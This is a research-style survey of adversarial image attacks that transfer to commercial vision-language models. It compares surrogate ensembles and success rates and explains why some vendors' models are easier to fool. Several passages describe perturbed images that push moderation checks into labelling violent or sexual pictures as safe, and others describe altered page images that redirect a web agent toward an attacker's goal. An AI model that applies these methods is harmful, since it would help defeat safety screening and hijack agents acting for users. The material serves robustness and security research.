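In September 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published an early test on a commercial assistant, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Their untargeted attack altered photographs using public encoders and models, without access to the weights of Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Bard misdescribed 22% of the altered photographs. The attack also misled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%.

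Attackers can now choose what a commercial model reports about most images. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues compared eight targeted attacks on six commercial models, using the same 1,000 pairs of source and target images for each model. As in their tests on InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, every attack except AdvDiffVLM had a budget of 16/255 and used the same five surrogates, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

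| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AnyAttack | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 11.2% | 11.6% | 27.7% | 32.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 28.5% | 42.5% | 53.5% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 34.8% |
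| Feature optimal alignment | 29.6% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 58.1% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3% | 45.4% | 63.0% | 72.3% | 50.6% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| Multi-paradigm attack | 39.0% | 45.3% | 62.1% | 72.4% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Extended feature optimal alignment | 67.2% | 69.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

Almost none of the 75.0% success rate can be accidental. Chain of Attack, which builds its image step by step using generated captions, succeeded on about one image in 1,000, so the rate of accidental success must be about that low.

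In August 2026 the team tried the three strongest attacks on five newer models.

| Victim model | M-Attack-v2 | Multi-paradigm attack | Extended feature optimal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
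| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The best attack's average fell from 75.0% to 66.7%, but much of that drop comes from the choice of models. Three of the five newer models belong to the GPT-5.6 family, which resists these attacks best. If each vendor counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer models are not always more robust.

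The newest models in other recent tests are slightly older. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), also from October, shows examples with GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of its altered images still worked when submitted through the vendors' ordinary web pages, so they survived whatever resizing or compression those pages apply. The examples don't show how often this happens.

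### Old claims and new victims

In the paper that introduced it, M-Attack had a reported success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In a later comparison by Jia and colleagues, it reached 28.5% on GPT-5.5 and 21.9% on GPT-5.4. The attacked models and the surrogates differed between the two tests, and the scoring rule may have differed too.

A stricter scoring rule can't explain the whole drop. Some tests accept lower similarity scores: *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses a threshold of 0.3 in one of its experiments. M-Attack's average similarity score on GPT-5.5 was 0.292, which limits how many images could pass at 0.3. The 28.5% that scored at least 0.5 contribute at least 0.1425 to the average. That leaves at most 0.1495 for the other images, enough for 49.8% of all images to score exactly 0.3. The success rate at the looser threshold is therefore at most

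28.5% + 49.8% = 78.3%

and probably well below that, because this calculation assumes that every remaining image scores either 0.3 or 0.

The main cause of the lower success rates is probably the victim models. The new surrogates don't explain the drop, because Nie and colleagues reran M-Attack in September 2026 with its original code and its original three CLIP encoders, and its success rate was only 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Results for the multi-paradigm attack also suggest this, because its surrogates, budget and scoring rule hardly changed. Its success rate fell from 78.4% of images with GPT-4o in its developers' own test to 45.3% with GPT-5.5 and 25.0% to 31.5% with the GPT-5.6 models.

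AnyAttack failed for a different reason. It averaged 0.6% on the six commercial models, and 2.1% in the test by Nie and colleagues, who used its original surrogates. But it also scored only 2.3% and 3.3% on the open model LLaVA-1.6, so it is too weak for us to infer anything about hidden encoders from its results.

Three commercial victim models appear in both retests, so we can check how well the results agree. Nie and colleagues call two of them "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1", but their references point to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each cell below, the first figure comes from Jia and colleagues and the second from Nie and colleagues.

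| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9%, 29.1% | 42.5%, 42.8% | 31.2%, 38.2% |
| Feature optimal alignment | 29.6%, 35.0% | 47.4%, 50.2% | 34.2%, 48.3% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 38.3%, 46.5% | 63.0%, 76.4% | 50.6%, 66.7% |
| Multi-paradigm attack | 39.0%, 43.5% | 62.1%, 76.7% | 67.5%, 77.6% |

The second figure is always higher. The multi-paradigm attack used the same surrogates in both tests, yet its results differ by 5 to 15 points. Differences of that size between laboratories could come from the image pairs, the prompts or the judge. Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack two extra surrogates, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, but its results differ by no more than 7 points, so the extra surrogates made no clear difference.

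### Questions, moderation and diagnosis

Nie and colleagues also tested O-Attack, their own attack on several late layers of the surrogates. It averaged 77.1% on ten models that they call commercial, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Some of the ten, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, so an attacker could use their actual encoders. O-Attack averaged 81.7% on 14 other models, but only 49.2% on Seed 2.0.

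Altered images also make models worse at answering questions. On short questions about photographs, with partial credit allowed, the average score of six models fell from 60.7 to 16.1 under O-Attack and to 29.3 under M-Attack. M-Attack roughly halved the score even though its target content appeared in only 39.7% of the models' descriptions, so an image that fails to convey the target can still hide enough of the original to cause a wrong answer.

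In a third test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to classify pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.5 identified 76.3% of them as unsafe before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A platform that relied on one of these models to screen uploads would let most of the altered pictures through.

Longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from O-Attack, which succeeded on 64% of images when the model answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at high effort. The difference may be noise, but it makes sense that longer reasoning didn't help, because it can't restore visual detail that the encoder has lost.

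Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, and GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them. The X-rays were divided evenly among four diagnoses, so random guessing among the four would be wrong 75% of the time. They show one X-ray that GPT-4.1 diagnosed correctly before it was altered, but they don't give the model's error rate on the full unaltered set, so we can't tell how much of the 61% the attack caused.

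### One surrogate, three surrogates, twelve

The grounding-driven attack of Zhang and colleagues, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash give wrong captions for at most about 20% of images, even at a perturbation budget of 16/255. That is hardly more than the 17.6% they recorded on LLaVA for an attack with no measurable effect. Success rates rose sharply, apparently at the default budget of 8/255, when they added two smaller CLIP encoders as surrogates and randomly transformed the image during optimization.

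| Attack, with three CLIP encoders and varied inputs | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-Bard | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| Xuanming Cui and colleagues | 52.0% | 45.6% | 59.0% |
| VT-Attack | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| Grounding-driven attack | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

In this test, GPT-5.4 was no harder to confuse than the older GPT-4o, although newer GPT models have become harder to steer towards chosen content.

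The experiment adds surrogates and random transformations at the same time, so it can't show which helped more. A test by Nie and colleagues suggests that an attacker can often succeed with one encoder. With a single CLIP surrogate, O-Attack succeeded on 60.0% of images, averaged over six models that include GPT-5.4. This was a targeted attack, which is usually harder. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and each step used ten different crops of the image, along with captions of the source and target. Two surrogates gave 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair, and three gave 81.4%. Adding a fourth, another CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on different data, raised this to 82.2%.

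The most systematic study of the number of surrogates is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They first worked with ordinary image classifiers, choosing between 1 and 64 surrogates at random and testing the images on seven other classifiers. The targeted success rate followed the rule

success rate = α log *T* + *C*

where *T* is the number of surrogates, and α and *C* depend on the victim and the target. Each doubling of *T* therefore adds the same number of points. The rule can only hold over a limited range, because no rate can exceed 100%.

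Large ensembles are hard to optimize against because each surrogate pulls the pixels in a somewhat different direction. When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of many classifiers, the gradients cancelled out and the attack stalled. They solved this with an optimizer that searches for changes on which the surrogates agree.

They also give a theoretical reason why more surrogates should help. The attacker finds the best altered image for only *T* models, and this image may do worse than the best one for the whole population of models that a victim might come from. If the *T* models are independent random draws from that population, the extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, so twelve surrogates should leave about a quarter of the extra loss that three do. But public models are not independent draws, as the paper acknowledges, and a private encoder may not belong to the same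 population.

To attack commercial models, Liu and colleagues used 12 public CLIP encoders and five targets: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description mentioned the target. The averages below cover all five targets.

| Victim model | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | Cat at 16/255 | Car at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 99% | 52% |
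| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 92% | 50% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 98% | 54% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for cats, ships and birds. Getting any of the models to describe a car was much harder, so the choice of object can matter more than which model is attacked. Making a model name one kind of object is easier than making its description match a whole scene, so these rates are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues.

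### A more general image or a lucky relative?

More surrogates could help because the attacker may find changes that affect encoders in general, or because the larger set may include an encoder related to the victim's hidden one.

In the classifier experiments, Liu and colleagues chose victims whose architectures differed from those of the surrogates, so the attacks probably work across models in general rather than relying on copied weights. Images made on the classifiers also worked to some extent on LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision, and again worked more often as the number of surrogates grew. The surrogates were trained on labelled photographs, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, which was trained on images paired with text.

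The shape of the curve rules out only the simplest version of the lucky-relative explanation, in which just one of the 64 available surrogates is related to the victim and an attack needs this relative to succeed. A random set of *T* surrogates would include it with probability *T*/64, which is 2% for one surrogate, 13% for eight and 50% for 32. About half of the total gain would then come from the last doubling, from 32 to 64. If many of the surrogates were related to the victim, the gains would come early and then level off. Liu and colleagues found roughly equal gains at each doubling, which some mixture of strong and weak relatives could still produce.

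Comparisons that hold the surrogates fixed are more direct. M-Attack, feature optimal alignment and O-Attack use the same three CLIP encoders, yet Nie and colleagues measured average success rates of 39.7%, 46.2% and 81.4% on six models. Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack and their own newest attack the same five surrogates and got 34.8% and 75.0%. Within each comparison, the attacks had the same chance of including a relative of the victim's encoder, so the gain must come from better use of the same surrogates. Relatives may still be necessary, since all these sets include CLIP, and a better method might make fuller use of a weakness that the victim has inherited from it.

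Nie and colleagues have a theorem that covers both possibilities. Let μ be the average similarity between the altered image and its target across the surrogates and the varied views of the image, and let σ be the standard deviation. Suppose that the victim responds like some reweighted mixture of those surrogates and views. Its similarity score is then at least

μ − √κ · σ

where κ measures how far the victim's mixture is from equal weights. A victim that behaves like the average surrogate has κ = 0 and a guaranteed score of μ. To see what happens when the victim is identical to one surrogate, ignore the varied views. With three surrogates, κ is then 2, so for μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 the guarantee is about 0.46. With 12 surrogates κ is 11, and the guarantee drops to about 0.27, because one encoder in a large set can score far below the average without changing it much.

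An attacker should therefore raise the average and reduce disagreement, as O-Attack's loss does. But the theorem isn't useful when no mixture of the surrogates resembles the victim. Nie and colleagues note that similar representations of ordinary photographs aren't enough to establish this resemblance.

Some attackers choose surrogates based on how the models were trained. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which plants false content in the stored images that AI agents later consult, uses three CLIP models. The paper's stated reason is that modern memory encoders also learn by matching images with text. This reasoning relies on the encoders learning similar features, but the same surrogates would also work well if some of those encoders were derived from CLIP.

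X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, draws on as many as 64 CLIP-style encoders. Running them all at every step would be slow, so the attack repeatedly picks a few that seem useful. It also looks for a single pattern that works on any photograph. But if the victim model uses a public encoder, such a broad pool is more likely to contain a relative of it. To test whether the attack succeeds because of such relatives or because it generalizes, researchers could repeat it on an open model after removing every relative of that model's encoder from the pool.

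The multi-paradigm attack combines encoders trained in different ways. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it beats M-Attack-v2 by 15 to 17 points on all three Gemini models, but the two attacks are within about a point and a half of each other on every GPT and Claude model. Both attacks used the same five surrogates, so the advantage on Gemini must come from how the multi-paradigm attack combines them or from another part of its design, such as its use of text. The advantage therefore does not show that Gemini's encoder resembles DINOv2 or InternVL's encoder, which the attack was designed to exploit.

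### Why Claude and GPT differ

The two older attacks in the August 2026 test succeed about 67% of the time on Claude Opus 5 but 25% to 32% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models. Perhaps this is because Claude's hidden encoder is more closely related to CLIP, but results at smaller budgets make that explanation less convincing. In the table, the first figure is for GPT-5.4 and the second for Claude 4.6, both from Nie and colleagues.

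| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 16%, 4% | 28%, 38% | 29%, 43% |
| Feature optimal alignment | 14%, 6% | 33%, 39% | 35%, 50% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 32%, 23% | 41%, 50% | 47%, 76% |
| Multi-paradigm attack | 25%, 10% | 35%, 56% | 44%, 77% |
| O-Attack | 52%, 40% | 64%, 63% | 77%, 82% |

All five attacks work better on GPT-5.4 than on Claude at 8/255, but better on Claude at 16/255. The rates at the two smaller budgets are whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 images. Any single difference could therefore be partly noise, but the reversal is too consistent to dismiss. If Claude were easier to fool because its encoder is closer to CLIP, it should be the easier target at every budget.

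Something may instead weaken small changes before they affect Claude's answer, while larger ones get through. Resizing, compression, or an encoder that responds only to fairly clear shapes could do this. Kimi K2.5 shows a similar pattern, with M-Attack's success rising from 2% at 8/255 to 18% and then 50% as the changes get larger. Its weights are public, so researchers could look inside it for the cause, which they can't do with Claude.

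The ranking of vendors by attack success has also changed over time. At 16/255, attacks built with Liu and colleagues' 12 CLIP encoders succeeded more often on GPT-4o (86%) than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%). Since then, OpenAI may have replaced or hardened its encoder or changed how it prepares images, and Anthropic may have made changes of its own.

The higher success rates against Claude at 16/255 don't depend on one attack method. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator and isn't restricted by the pixel limit, succeeded on 28% and 32% of images with the first two Claude models that Jia and colleagues tested, compared with 11% to 12% on GPT and 6% to 7% on Gemini. The Claude models may give more weight to faint shapes when they describe a picture. They may also describe the altered image and the target in more similar words, which would raise their scores.

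The newest attack succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna 55.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the multi-paradigm attack with the same surrogates. GPT-5.6's resistance to an attack therefore does not show that the attackers had no surrogate related to its encoder. If a researcher had tested only the older attack, the encoder would have seemed much less like CLIP than the newer results suggest.

### What a successful attack reveals about the encoder

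A strong attack is a poor way to identify a hidden encoder, because it works on nearly everything. The newest attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded on 88.5% of images with LLaVA-1.6, whose earlier versions contain CLIP, and on 82.1% with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, which has no documented link to any surrogate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a hidden encoder is of the first or the second kind. After one successful image, the probability of the first kind rises only from 50% to

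88.5 / (88.5 + 82.1) = 52%

Testing thousands of images would not show whether a difference between models comes from their image encoders, because models differ by several points for many other reasons, including their language models and how they prepare images.

An attack that works only on closely related encoders would reveal more about a hidden encoder than one that works on many. Mei and colleagues' attack ruined the captions of models that contain the surrogate encoder and hardly affected two models that don't. If the same images ruined a commercial model's captions, that model would be much more likely to contain the surrogate encoder too. A researcher could also make weak attacks on many public encoders, then see which ones work on the hidden model and which open models show the same pattern.

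Zhang and colleagues' experiments with one surrogate come closest to such a test. At 16/255, their attack on CLIP ViT-L/14 spoiled about 66% of LLaVA's captions but no more than about 20% of those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either commercial model is therefore unlikely to have used an unchanged copy of that encoder in the way LLaVA does. The test doesn't rule out other sizes of CLIP, a copy trained much further, or a copy that receives the image in tiles.

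The same surrogate did have some effect on a simpler task, classifying CIFAR-10 pictures. At 8/255, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 2.2% to 32.0%, and Gemini's from 8.0% to 31.8%. GPT-4o therefore lost about 30% of its correct answers and Gemini about 26%, compared with 63% for LLaVA.

### A web agent with a known component

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving a commercial model a component that the attacker knows. Chen Henry Wu and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024), which tested agents that used GPT-4V to carry out tasks on websites. The attacker could alter one image on a page, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256 of its range, and tried to make the agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

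Some of the agents also used an open captioning model, which passed a description of each image to GPT-4V. The attacker could download this captioner and optimize the image directly against it. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal 75% of the time. When Wu and colleagues removed the captioner, the attacker had to rely on transfer from a group of CLIP models, and the success rate fell to 21%, or to 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions.

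GPT-4V was the same hidden model in all three cases, so the difference comes from the rest of the system and the attack it allowed. Access to the captioner clearly helped, but it gave the attacker more than a matching encoder would. The attacker had the entire captioning model and could make it produce chosen words, which GPT-4V then read as a description of the page. With encoder reuse, the attacker has only the encoder and must still get the false content through a private projector and language model.

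The 43% result also shows that the attack does not require a known component. GPT-4V's own captions repeated enough of the false content to double the CLIP attack's success rate, perhaps because the agent gave more weight to a written description than to the image alone. Removing an open captioner blocks the easiest attack, but the agent's own captions can still mislead it.
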